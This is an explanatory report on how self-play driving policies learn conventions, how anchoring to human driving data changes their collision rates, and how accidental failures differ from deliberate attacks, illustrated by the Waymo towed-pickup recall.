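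Each rule is also stable, because a car that breaks it while the other follows it either crashes or leaves both waiting. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a convention as one of several equilibria in a game where players must coordinate.

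A right-first policy and a left-first policy fail whenever they meet. If the right-first car is on the right, both cars go and they crash. If it is on the left, both wait and neither arrives. Yet each policy has a perfect record with copies of itself, and a tester who looked only at those records could not tell which rule either policy had learned.

Self-play became famous through games such as Go and chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and any equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against every opponent. Two drivers, however, can both win or both lose, and Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent then has no such guarantee when it meets partners it did not train with. They ran self-play in a simulated traffic game and two other kinds of coordination problem, and in each it could settle on any of several incompatible conventions.

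Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied agents that must cooperate with a stranger without time to learn its habits. The researchers assume that the stranger has also trained for such meetings, which is not true of human drivers. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) adds that methods of this type avoid specialised conventions and so fail with partners who use them. Traffic is full of such conventions, from priority signs to the side of the road people drive on, so a driving policy has to learn the ones already in use.

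In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues tested a policy whose convention for giving way differed from the human one. They built 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars without colliding, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although the stop line required the other car to do so. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

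The reward had no term for stop lines, so it did not depend on which car went first as long as the copies agreed. A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. The group did not repeat these scenes with human or scripted drivers, so the result shows a mismatch with human expectations but not how many crashes it would cause.

The same study offers some evidence that a driver's safety in self-play depends on the other driver. Each simulated driver had a random weight between 0 and 1 on its collision penalty. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a driver whose weight was below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference. The group suggests that this is because a driver has limited ability to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation.

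### Changing who drives the other cars

A tester can measure this dependence by keeping the policy, maps and starting positions fixed and changing only who drives the other cars. In the earlier notation, this partner-swap test replaces h, the other drivers' habits, and leaves the physics D unchanged. If the collision rate rises, the new partners are responsible, but they may be either unfamiliar to the policy or harder to drive among. To tell which, the tester needs a second policy that trained with the new partners.

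Cornelisse and colleagues ran this test, including the second policy, in June 2026. They used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each scene included a map and the starting points and destinations of up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The group trained policies by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and tested them on 10,000 scenes held out of training.

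The plain self-play policy collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of itself. In log replay, where it controlled only the recording car, it collided in the 2.7% of cases mentioned earlier and was at fault in 2.1%. The two totals are not perfectly comparable because the self-play rate averages over every road user the policy controlled, while the replay rate covers one car per scene, whose route may be harder or easier than average. The paper also compares at-fault collisions alone, and that rate differs by 1.5 percentage points between the two settings.

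The group then trained other agents directly against the replays. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replay scenes, about a tenth of the plain self-play rate. Most of the plain policy's at-fault collisions in replay were therefore avoidable, at least for an agent used to traffic that never reacts. But the replay-trained agents also did worse when the other drivers changed, with a collision rate of 0.8–1.2% when copies of them drove every car.

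Cornelisse and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that practice with reactive, changing partners makes a policy more robust. Their evidence is a comparison of these agents with self-play policies that also had some human data, which collided in about 0.2% of self-play cases. Plain self-play policies collided in 1.0% of those cases, no better than the agents trained on replays. The safer conclusion is that each kind of training best prepares a policy for the kind of traffic it trained in.

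### Collisions that the ego vehicle could not avoid

In log replay, the other cars do not react to the policy's car, so they may hit it when it stops for a good reason, even though any real driver would have avoided the collision.

At-fault scoring is meant to remove such cases. Cornelisse and colleagues use a rule from NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving systems. Under this rule, the ego vehicle is at fault if, at the moment of impact, the other vehicle is in front of it and the ego vehicle is moving towards that vehicle. This excludes most collisions in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind or from the side. For the plain self-play policy, the rule removes 0.6 of the 2.7 percentage points.

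The rule is based only on the moment of impact, so it can blame the wrong vehicle. If a replayed car cuts in sharply a few metres ahead, the ego vehicle may be unable to stop in time, but it is still classed as at fault because the other car is in front. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that some of their at-fault collisions are of this kind. The opposite error can occur when an ego vehicle pulls out in front of faster traffic, as the truck did in the experiment by Hoel and colleagues. If it is then struck from behind, it is classed as not at fault even though it caused the crash.

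Sisask and colleagues instead reviewed individual failures. They ran their policy in Waymax, with IDM controlling the other vehicles, and examined 56 scenes in which the policy collided or left the road.

| Cause of failure | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle | 20% |
| Ego vehicle drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| Ego vehicle's rear end hit the edge as it turned away | 14% |
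| A vehicle ahead or from the side braked, and the ego vehicle hit it | 14% |
| Ego vehicle left too little room when passing | 13% |
| Ego vehicle entered another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

About a third of these failures involved only the edge of the road, and a fifth were simulation faults. The braking and lane-entry cases, a quarter of the total, are consistent with a policy that relies on others to keep moving or make room. In the lane-entry cases, the other vehicle hit the ego vehicle from the side or from behind. Under the NAVSIM rule, the ego vehicle would not be at fault in many of these collisions, so at-fault scoring can leave out crashes that result from relying on cooperation.

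The group concludes that its policy's heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation is one likely reason it did worse than Gigaflow. The policy collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%. Since Gigaflow was also trained through self-play, self-play does not inevitably produce this weakness.

Some coordination failures do not involve a collision, so a test that counts only collisions would miss them. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching from the other direction. The policy's car and the oncoming vehicle both braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. The same outcome occurs in the crossing example when both cars wait.

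### Merging among drivers who never make room

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* changes a policy's partners in a simpler setting, a forced merge. One car must join a single lane from a ramp, and its partners are the eight cars already in that lane. In training, one network set the acceleration of all nine cars, with a reward that favoured a speed of 15 m/s, gentle acceleration and safe distances.

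The study then tested the merging car in 500 random scenes with three kinds of partner. It had no collisions among the trained cars or among IDM cars. The third kind kept a constant speed whatever happened, to represent distracted or uncooperative drivers. Among these, the merging car collided in 15.4 of the 500 scenes (3.1%), averaged over five training runs.

| Partners | Collisions in 500 scenes | Average smallest distance to another car | Average speed of merging car |
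|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 0 | 40.7 m | 11.0 m/s |
| IDM | 0 | 13.6 m | 5.7 m/s |
| Constant speed | 15.4 | 25.8 m | 1.8 m/s |

In the IDM case, the merging car had no collisions, but its smallest distance from other cars fell by two thirds. Counting only collisions would miss this loss of margin. Among the constant-speed cars, it sensibly slowed almost to a crawl but still had some collisions.

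Habits that the nine cars developed together do not seem to explain those collisions. The study also trained a merging policy on its own, in traffic where IDM drove all the other cars, and that policy collided at practically the same rate among the constant-speed cars, in 15.6 of 500 scenes. Neither policy had trained with cars that ignore a merging vehicle. The study had no third policy that had trained with such cars, so it is unclear how many of the collisions were avoidable.

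In 100 merges based on recordings from the I-80 motorway in the United States, the jointly trained policy had no collisions, while the policy trained alone had an average of 3.6. The recorded human drivers also had none. Replaying recorded traffic can make a merge easier as well as harder, because the recorded drivers may already have made room for the human who merged there. Even so, training with cooperative cars did not make the policy worse at merging among recorded ones.

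### Keeping a policy close to human driving

If several conventions earn the same reward, a small extra incentive can determine which one a policy learns. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed giving the learner some observations of the population it will later join. Cornelisse and colleagues use two steps to apply a similar idea to driving.

First, they train a network to predict what a human driver would do, using recordings of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. This network, called the anchor, gives a probability τ(a | o) to each action a when the driver observes o. Then they freeze the anchor and train the driving policy π from scratch by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from it:

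training loss = PPO loss + λ · average of Σ τ(a | o) ln[τ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

This sum over all actions is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. For example, if the anchor gives a 90% probability to waiting at a junction and 10% to going, the divergence is 0.04 for a policy that waits 80% of the time, 1.76 for one that waits 10% of the time, and 3.8 for one that waits 1% of the time. The penalty is therefore small for small differences but large when the policy almost never does what humans usually do.

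The weight λ was only 0.075, so the policy could still depart from the anchor when doing so earned enough reward. The group calculates the penalty in the states that the policy reaches, many of which do not occur in the recordings because recorded drivers seldom get into the awkward positions that a learner does.

The table shows the results on the 10,000 test scenes. The last row is for SMART, a model trained to imitate human driving, without self-play.

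| Training | Collisions among copies | All collisions in replay | At-fault collisions in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1.0% ± 0.4 | 2.7% ± 0.5 | 2.1% ± 0.5 |
| Self-play, 10 minutes of human data | 1.0% ± 0.7 | 3.9% ± 0.6 | 1.4% ± 0.4 |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 2.0% ± 0.4 | 0.7% ± 0.3 |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.2% ± 0.1 | 1.6% ± 0.4 | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 0.8% ± 0.3 |
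| Imitation only, 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving, taken from 200 scenes, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data did not clearly reduce them further. The anchor trained on those 30 minutes drove poorly on its own, completing only 37% of replay scenes without a collision or leaving the road. The policy evidently learned to drive well through self-play, while the anchor helped by indicating which of many workable styles was the human one.

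Total collisions fell much less than at-fault collisions. With 30 minutes of human data, collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, plausibly because the anchored policy drives more slowly, which gives replayed cars more time to run into it. It also left the road in 1.4% of replay scenes, up from 0.6%. The share of scenes it completed without colliding or leaving the road therefore barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

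Plain self-play policies finished their trips in an average of 38 steps, and anchored ones took 64. The discount factor encourages faster trips. At 0.99 per step, a reward is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64, so the faster trip earns about 30% more. People want to arrive on time but do not usually try to arrive as early as possible. In the group's recordings, the anchored policies also kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

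Crashes became less severe as well as less frequent. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the sudden change in the ego vehicle's velocity at impact, Δv, which is a strong predictor of injury:

Δv = 1.1 · closing speed · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the ego vehicle and the other road user, and the factor 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. For two cars of equal mass, Δv is 55% of the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when Δv exceeds 15 mph (6.7 m/s), which such cars reach at a closing speed of about 44 km/h. Of the plain policy's 213 at-fault collisions, 23.3% exceeded this level, compared with 2.0% of the anchored policy's 62. Severe crashes therefore fell from about 50 to about one in the same 10,000 scenes. The largest Δv fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s.

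The benefit is smaller in absolute terms when drivers have to coordinate closely. The group picked the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths and ran each one ten times. The at-fault collision rate of the policies with at least 30 minutes of human data rose to 2.1–2.8%, three to four times their usual level, and that of plain self-play reached 4.9%. The imitation model's rate was 2.7%, so the anchored policies largely lost their clear advantage over it in at-fault collisions. They still completed at least 93% of the scenes, compared with 43% for the imitation model.

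Cornelisse and colleagues think the short recordings are partly to blame, because they contain few close interactions for a policy to learn from. Some of the collisions also happened because replayed cars cut in and left almost no room to react.

In the same 200 scenes with IDM cars, the at-fault rate was 3.8% for plain self-play and 2.2–3.6% with at least 30 minutes of human data. The anchor helped less than it did with human replays, as one would expect if part of its benefit came from learning human conventions, since IDM does not follow most of them.

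### Larger models of human driving

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much bigger anchor, a model with 3.2 million parameters trained on about 500,000 recorded scenes. The model has access to the whole scene, while each simulated driver observes only its surroundings. They added a KL penalty that mainly discourages actions to which the model assigns low probability. They also tried a reward for actions to which it assigns high probability.

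The main measure, a realism score, compares the speeds, interactions and road positions of simulated drivers with those of recorded humans. Plain self-play scored 0.710 and the anchored policy 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran at about a tenth of the speed. In a separate test of the components, the reward for likely actions did not help on its own (0.69, against 0.70 without it), but the KL penalty raised the score to 0.73. Human drivers do different things in the same situation, and rewarding likely actions made the policy's behaviour less varied.

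As with the 30-minute anchor, the quality of the reference model mattered less than one might expect. Policies still scored about 0.73 when Chang and colleagues used a small reference model that scored only 0.64. However, Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in the main experiments followed recorded human paths during training. It is therefore hard to separate the benefit of the anchor from the benefit of training alongside recorded human paths.

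A high realism score also does not prove that a policy is safe. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model had the highest realism score but more at-fault collisions than the anchored policies. Chang and colleagues found that the score can penalise safe driving. For example, if sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to touch, a simulated driver loses points for avoiding the contact.

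Anchored policies can also drive the other cars in a test, which addresses the objection to log replay more directly than rules about fault do. Chang and colleagues scored learned and rule-based planners in three kinds of traffic: replayed cars, cars driven by the imitation model and cars driven by anchored policies. Scores in anchored traffic correlated less with replay scores than scores in the imitation model's traffic did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their cars react more realistically. A low correlation with replay shows that the choice of other cars affects how planners compare, but it would also occur if the new cars were unrealistic in some other way.

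### Policies from separate training runs

If chance in training decides which convention emerges, policies from separate runs should have trouble driving alongside each other. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with cross-play in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore by self-play on a map of the city, with a KL penalty for departing from the Boston policy. The method needs human driving data from Boston but none from Singapore.

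The group repeated the self-play stage five times with different random seeds, saving 19 versions of each run's policy at different points in training. For each version, it paired the policies from the five runs in every combination. The policies' average success rate with a partner from another run never differed from their rate with a copy of themselves by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the runs had not developed incompatible conventions. For the most successful version, both rates were 94.3%.

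Wang and colleagues credit the shared Boston policy, which was both the starting point and the anchor for all five runs. That explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require a comparison with unanchored runs, and they report cross-play only for anchored policies. They also trained policies from scratch without the Boston model. These policies succeeded about 99% of the time among their own copies, more often than the anchored ones, but were clearly less realistic. This fits the idea that a policy can coordinate very well with itself in a way that is not human.

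A policy that succeeds in cross-play may still fail among people. When Wang and colleagues replaced the partners with replayed human trajectories, the success rate fell below the self-play level, though it stayed far above that of the unadapted Boston policy. They suggest that merges and yields that depend on cooperation fail when the other car does not respond. The replayed cars could not respond at all, so the test itself may again account for part of the drop. Policies with the same anchor can also be wrong about other drivers in the same way, and pairing them with each other would not reveal this.

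A policy can train among copies of itself and other kinds of traffic at the same time. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* compared a policy that trained alone among replayed and IDM cars with one that also had up to ten copies of itself on the road. Their average scores over six evaluations were similar, although the self-play version had received twice as many training updates. Adding copies to the other traffic brought no consistent advantage and did no obvious harm.

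Testing a policy against only one kind of unfamiliar driver can mislead, since the policy may cope with IDM and fail with log replay. BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *CounterPlay*, therefore tests the same policy in eight kinds of traffic, which range from rule-based followers to log replay and include cautious, normal and aggressive versions of a learned driver.

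Wei and colleagues found that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy were timeouts, in which it kept giving way or remained stuck. Their method returns to a point before such a failure and lets the policy try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style. The policy learns from a successful retry only if the retry doesn't cause another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than before. This keeps the policy from solving a standoff by forcing others into danger. The additional training took 1% as many steps as the original self-play and improved the scores in all eight kinds of traffic.

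## How accidental failure differs from a malicious attack

A driver who brakes hard in front of an automated car may have seen a dog, or may want the car behind to crash. If the braking is identical, the policy receives the same observations and takes the same action, and the car has the same collision. But the driver's reason for braking affects how often such collisions will happen, whether a fix to the policy will keep working, and who is responsible for them.

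### Five criteria

Intent defines an attack. The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario". This definition doesn't depend on the outcome, so deliberately trying to make a driving policy cause a crash is an attack even if the policy avoids the crash. A fatal collision with a driver who was looking at a phone is not an attack, because the driver didn't intend it.

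An attack is more dangerous when the attacker knows the policy. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), describes attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the system and their capabilities. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which input would disturb it most, while a black-box attacker can only try things and watch the response. A commuter who has driven among robotaxis for months has some black-box knowledge, which does no harm unless the commuter wants to use it. Someone who wants a crash but knows nothing about the policy has to guess which manoeuvre will work or ram the car, which a human driver couldn't prevent either.

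Attackers also choose their behaviour because it causes failure, whereas ordinary drivers brake, merge and drift for reasons unrelated to how well a particular policy handles it. However, choosing behaviour that may cause failure is not always malicious. Hoel and colleagues put a stopped car in front of their truck to test whether it could handle the situation, and testers now train adversarial vehicles to search for such failures automatically.

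After a developer repairs a weakness in a driving policy, an attacker can search for another, which ordinary drivers do not do. Suppose ten manoeuvres each cause a policy to crash, and ordinary drivers perform each of them in 1 of 1,000 encounters, so that 1 encounter in 100 ends in a crash. If the developer repairs nine of the ten weaknesses, the crash rate in ordinary traffic falls by 90%. An attacker who relied on one of the nine has to find the tenth, but can then cause crashes as reliably as before.

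Attackers also work within limits. These include the size of the disturbance, the number of tries, the timing and physical feasibility, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of the safety of learned world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions. An attacker in another car also risks injury in the collision and arrest afterwards. These limits determine which attacks a policy has to withstand.

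### Average failure and worst-case failure

In ordinary traffic, the crash rate is the average over behaviours already described, with p(b) the probability of behaviour b and f(b) the probability that the policy crashes when b occurs. If drivers' habits change, a new distribution q replaces p:

E[fail] = Σ q(b) · f(b), summed over behaviours b

The best an attacker can do is to pick the single worst behaviour from the set B of feasible ones:

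max fail = the largest f(b) for any b in B

Suppose 1% of feasible manoeuvres are certain to cause a crash and the rest are harmless. A driver who picks manoeuvres at random needs 69 encounters to reach a 50% chance of causing at least one crash. An attacker who knows which manoeuvres work causes a crash on the first attempt.

An attacker can also learn through practice. With a copy of the policy in a simulator, an attacker could try random manoeuvres until one caused a crash. After 300 tries, the chance of having found at least one such manoeuvre is 95%, and nobody on the road notices the failed tries. An attacker who had to experiment on real cars would need just as many tries, and each would risk discovery. This is why security researchers count an attacker's queries.

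A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the example below, policy A has specific weaknesses, while policy B occasionally reacts too slowly no matter what the other driver does.

| Policy | When it crashes | Random driver | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always, in 1% of manoeuvres | 1% | 100% |
| B | 3% of the time, in every manoeuvre | 3% | 3% |

A developer who worried only about accidents would choose A, and one who expected frequent attacks would choose B. A crash rate measured in ordinary traffic is not enough to choose between them, because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed across manoeuvres.

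A tester who measures the worst case doesn't need to know how often real drivers choose each behaviour in B, because if no behaviour in B causes a crash more than 3% of the time, no mixture of those behaviours can either. But the result depends on what B includes. If B includes a lorry that swerves head-on into the car's lane 10 metres away, every policy is certain to fail, and the measure no longer separates good policies from bad ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything real drivers do that B leaves out. A tester therefore has to justify the limits of B as carefully as someone who estimates an average has to justify q.

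### Attacks as the worst possible change in traffic

An attack can be treated mathematically as an especially bad change of distribution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) used this view in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* to train networks that resist tampered inputs. They let an imaginary adversary shift the whole training distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance, and trained the network on the shifted data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

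For one version of this distance, the link is exact. As *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) explains for classifiers, the average loss when an adversary can alter each example by up to ε equals the worst average loss over all distributions within distance ε:

E[max loss(x + δ), for |δ| ≤ ε] = max E′[loss(x)], over distributions within ε of the original

Here E is the average over the original distribution and E′ is the average over the shifted one. The distance is the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any single piece of probability may move. The equality holds because moving every example to the worst point within its reach produces one of the allowed distributions, and no other allowed distribution is worse.

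The result also applies to other drivers' behaviour if x stands for what they do in an episode and they do not react to the ego vehicle. In the earlier braking example, the car keeps a 10-metre gap and avoids hitting a leader that brakes at 5 m/s², but hits one that brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose the leaders in training braked at 3, 4 or 5 m/s², a third at each rate, so the car never crashed. Suppose also that each leader's braking can then change by at most 1 m/s².

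| Change in the leaders' braking | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Every leader brakes 1 m/s² more gently | 0 |
| Each leader brakes 1 m/s² harder or more gently, with equal chance | 1 in 6 |
| An adversary chooses each leader's change | 1 in 3 |

The adversary needs to alter only the leaders who braked at 5 m/s². If the limit applied to the average change instead of to each leader, the adversary could leave the gentlest third of leaders unchanged and raise the braking of the middle third from 4 to 6 m/s² and of the hardest third from 5 to 6 m/s². The average change would still be 1 m/s², but the crash rate would double to 2 in 3. The harm an attack can do therefore depends on how the analyst measures the size of a change.

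Real changes in traffic seldom resemble the worst case. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines the difference between a model's worst loss within the allowed distance and its loss under the shift that the analyst expects. The two losses are equal if the expected shift is a worst-case one. Otherwise, a developer who trains for the worst case sacrifices some performance to protect against traffic that does not occur. In the braking example, random changes cause half as many crashes as the adversary does. Preparing a driving policy for the adversary might make it leave longer gaps and take slower trips.

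The equation does not show how the change comes about. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the adversarial setting as a game in which the learner first chooses a model and the adversary then responds to it. Because the adversary moves second, the maximum is the right quantity. Accidental changes, such as rain on a Friday evening or a rise in tailgating, are not responses to the policy's weights. An adversary would also respond to each repaired version, so the developer would have to solve the problem again, but the equation describes only one round. It also leaves out the attacker's motives, which a court could examine.

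The limit ε can also mislead, because an attack may involve only a slight change in timing, while an accidental change can be very large. A policy that withstands every small, malicious change may therefore still fail when an ordinary car breaks down. In the truck experiment, the stopped car was 15 metres per second slower than the slowest desired speed in training.

### Where published definitions draw the line

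Most definitions distinguish accidental failures from attacks by intent, but some combine intent with unfamiliarity. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, separates intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones, which include distributional shift and incomplete testing. It classes seven of its eleven kinds of attack as breaking no traditional rule of access or authorisation, because the attacker sends the system the sort of input that any legitimate user could send. Similarly, a driver can brake in front of an automated car without gaining access to its computers.

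*UniAda*, a 2024 attack method that Zhang, Keung and colleagues posted online in 2026, distinguishes accidents from attacks differently. The method adds imperceptible changes to camera images so that driving networks steer and accelerate wrongly. The paper calls this an intentional attack and says that the altered image conforms to the training distribution. In what it calls an unintentional attack, someone accidentally sends the network an input from a different distribution, and the shift makes the network fail. This definition ties intent to familiar inputs and accident to unfamiliar ones. It also applies the word "attack" to failures that nobody intended, which would include one caused by a driver braking for a dog.

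The October 2026 survey of world models by Wang and colleagues distinguishes accidental failure from attack by cause alone. It calls unusual or out-of-distribution operation non-adversarial when it arises from the environment and not from deliberate manipulation. This definition classifies the dog correctly, but it needs an addition for driving, because other drivers are part of a driving policy's environment and are also capable of deliberate manipulation. An analyst has to ask why a driver behaved unusually, not just whether the behaviour came from outside the car.

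*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides dangerous test scenes into adversarial attacks on perception, natural shifts such as bad weather or sensor noise, and accident-prone scenes in which surrounding vehicles behave dangerously. It does not address motive. That works for a test bench, where the tester controls the other cars, but it would not help an investigator decide why a real driver swerved.

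Intent and unfamiliarity are separate properties, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Behaviour common in training | Behaviour absent or rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | A driver has noticed that a policy misjudges a certain ordinary merge, and repeats it to cause a crash | A driver stops in a fast lane to make the policy hit the car |
| No intent to cause failure | An ordinary cut-in defeats a policy that never learned to handle it | A car breaks down in a lane where every training car was moving |

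The *UniAda* definition covers only the top left and bottom right cells. The forced lane changes in the experiment by Yan and colleagues belong in the bottom left cell, because they were random and had probably been part of the policies' training.

Attackers have a good reason to prefer unfamiliar behaviour, the top right cell of the table. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversaries can exploit a mismatch between training data and the real world. Attackers therefore often use the same weaknesses that cause accidents. But unfamiliar behaviour is also more conspicuous. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, or to get past a detector of unfamiliar situations, may prefer an ordinary manoeuvre at a dangerous moment. Each part of such an attack would be common in training, though the precise combination might not be. This blurs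 the line between the table's columns but not between its rows, which don't depend on the training data.

### Drivers who take advantage of a cautious car

Some behaviour falls between accident and attack. Suppose a driver has learned that automated cars always brake when somebody cuts in, and starts cutting in front of them through gaps too small to risk with a human driver behind. Like an attacker, this driver knows something about the policy, chooses the behaviour because of how the policy will respond, and will adapt if the response changes, but the driver wants to avoid a crash.

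The driver has a goal other than making the policy fail, such as saving time. If cutting in saves five seconds, and the driver would give up 100 hours to avoid a crash, the manoeuvre is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 72,000. The driver therefore has to judge how reliably the car will yield, and may be wrong. The car may yield reliably on a dry road but too late in a situation the driver has never tried, or an update may have made it more assertive. Either could lead to a crash that nobody intended, which would count as an accident even though the driver's knowledge of the policy helped to cause it.

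These drivers make training difficult because their behaviour depends on the policy. In the crossing example from the discussion of self-play, a driver who knows that the ego vehicle always waits will always go. A less predictable human driver would not have encouraged this, so recordings from human-driven cars would contain few examples. The distribution of other drivers' behaviour, p(b), therefore changes after the policy reaches the road, and a developer who measured traffic perfectly before launch could still have the wrong p(b) a year later.

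A person who stands in front of an automated car to keep it from leaving wants it to stop, and the policy does what its developer intended by not running anyone over. Whether this is an attack depends on what counts as failure. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which make an agent take an unintended action, from attacks on availability, which keep it from functioning properly. Blocking a car is an attack on availability if the blocker means to put it out of service, but a test that counts only crashes would record the encounter as a success for the policy.

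Another international standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and what it calls feature abuse, which is deliberate action that clearly violates the system's intended use. A table in the standard extends foreseeable misuse to "other road participants", and the definition of misuse excludes any use intended to cause harm.

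Under this wording, ISO 21448 covers a driver who cuts in to save time, because the behaviour is easy to foresee and the driver intends no harm. Deliberately blocking the car is closer to feature abuse, which the standard excludes. The wording does not settle every case, because "use of the system" is an awkward way to describe what the driver of another car does.

### What one collision can reveal

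A vehicle's recordings can show where the other car was and how hard it braked, but not what its driver intended. Even a manoeuvre that perfectly fits an attack may be innocent, because innocent drivers far outnumber attackers.

Suppose 1 driver in 1,000 wants to make an automated car crash and knows how to do it every time. Other drivers happen to perform the fatal manoeuvre in 1 of 100 encounters. After one crash, the probability that the driver was an attacker is:

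0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

If the same driver causes a crash in the same way in a second encounter, the probability rises to about 91%. All the numbers are invented, and a lower share of attackers would reduce both results. The calculation also assumes that an innocent driver's two encounters are independent. They are not independent if the driver always follows too closely or has brakes that always grab, because the behaviour will recur without any intent to cause harm.

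Better evidence would compare the driver's conduct in different conditions. If a driver brakes sharply in front of automated cars but never in front of human-driven ones, habit is a poor explanation. If the driver switches to a different manoeuvre soon after a software update, that would suggest the driver is adapting to the policy. So would a series of near misses whose timing gets gradually closer to the moment at which the policy fails. If a manoeuvre causes a failure only when timed to within a tenth of a second, two successes in two attempts are much harder to explain by chance than if almost any timing would work.

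Evidence from outside the car can settle whether another driver attacked it deliberately. Messages, a copy of the driving software or a record of practice runs would show that the driver understood the system and planned the attack. Roadside camera footage of a dog in the road would suggest instead that the driver was reacting to the dog. Treating self-driving cars differently from human-driven ones does not prove an attack, because a driver might exploit their caution just to save time. Clearer evidence may not exist, so an investigator may have to leave the question of intent open.

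A security team can begin work before anyone knows whether the other road user meant to cause the failure, because ISO/SAE defines a cybersecurity incident as a situation in the field that "can involve" the exploitation of a vulnerability. Developers need to fix the weakness in either case, since an innocent driver could trigger it next time.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

The collisions of two Waymo cars with the same pickup truck show how to use the criteria to classify a real failure. The cars do not run a pure reinforcement learning policy, so the collisions are not evidence about how often such policies fail.

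According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was improperly towing a pickup on 11 December 2023. The pickup was facing backwards, at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had riders, nobody was injured and the damage was minor.

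Waymo blamed the collisions on its software, which had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. The company's account does not attribute the collisions to a failure to detect the pickup or to interference with the cars' sensors.

Nothing in the account suggests that the tow truck's driver wanted a collision or knew anything about Waymo's software. The driver was towing improperly, but that does not show an intent to make the policy fail. On this evidence, the failure was accidental and arose because the situation was unfamiliar to the software. Waymo's description of the scenario as rare is consistent with this, although the company does not say whether its training data contained anything similar.

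Two collisions with the same pickup within minutes are weak evidence of an attack here, because they were far from independent. The pickup stayed at the same angle, and both cars had the same weakness because they ran the same software. Two human drivers would have had different habits and perhaps different reactions, but many cars running the same software can all fail in the same way.

Waymo began installing a software fix across its fleet nine days after the collisions and finished after 32 days, on 12 January 2024. The recall affected about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024). Until a car was updated, someone who understood the cause could in principle have used the same arrangement against it.

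Two hypothetical variations on the case show how the classification depends on the facts. In the first, someone reads about the collisions before the update is complete and tows a pickup at the same angle in front of Waymo cars. In the second, a tow truck driver who knows about the collisions sets off with a badly aligned pickup because straightening it would take half an hour.

| Criterion | Phoenix, December 2023 | Deliberate copy (hypothetical) | Careless driver who knows (hypothetical) |
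|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause failure | No sign of any | Yes | Unclear; the driver may only want to save time |
| Knowledge of the weakness | No sign of any | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for the angle | Improper towing | Expected collision | Convenience, as far as anyone can tell |
| Likely response to the repair | None | Looks for another arrangement | None |

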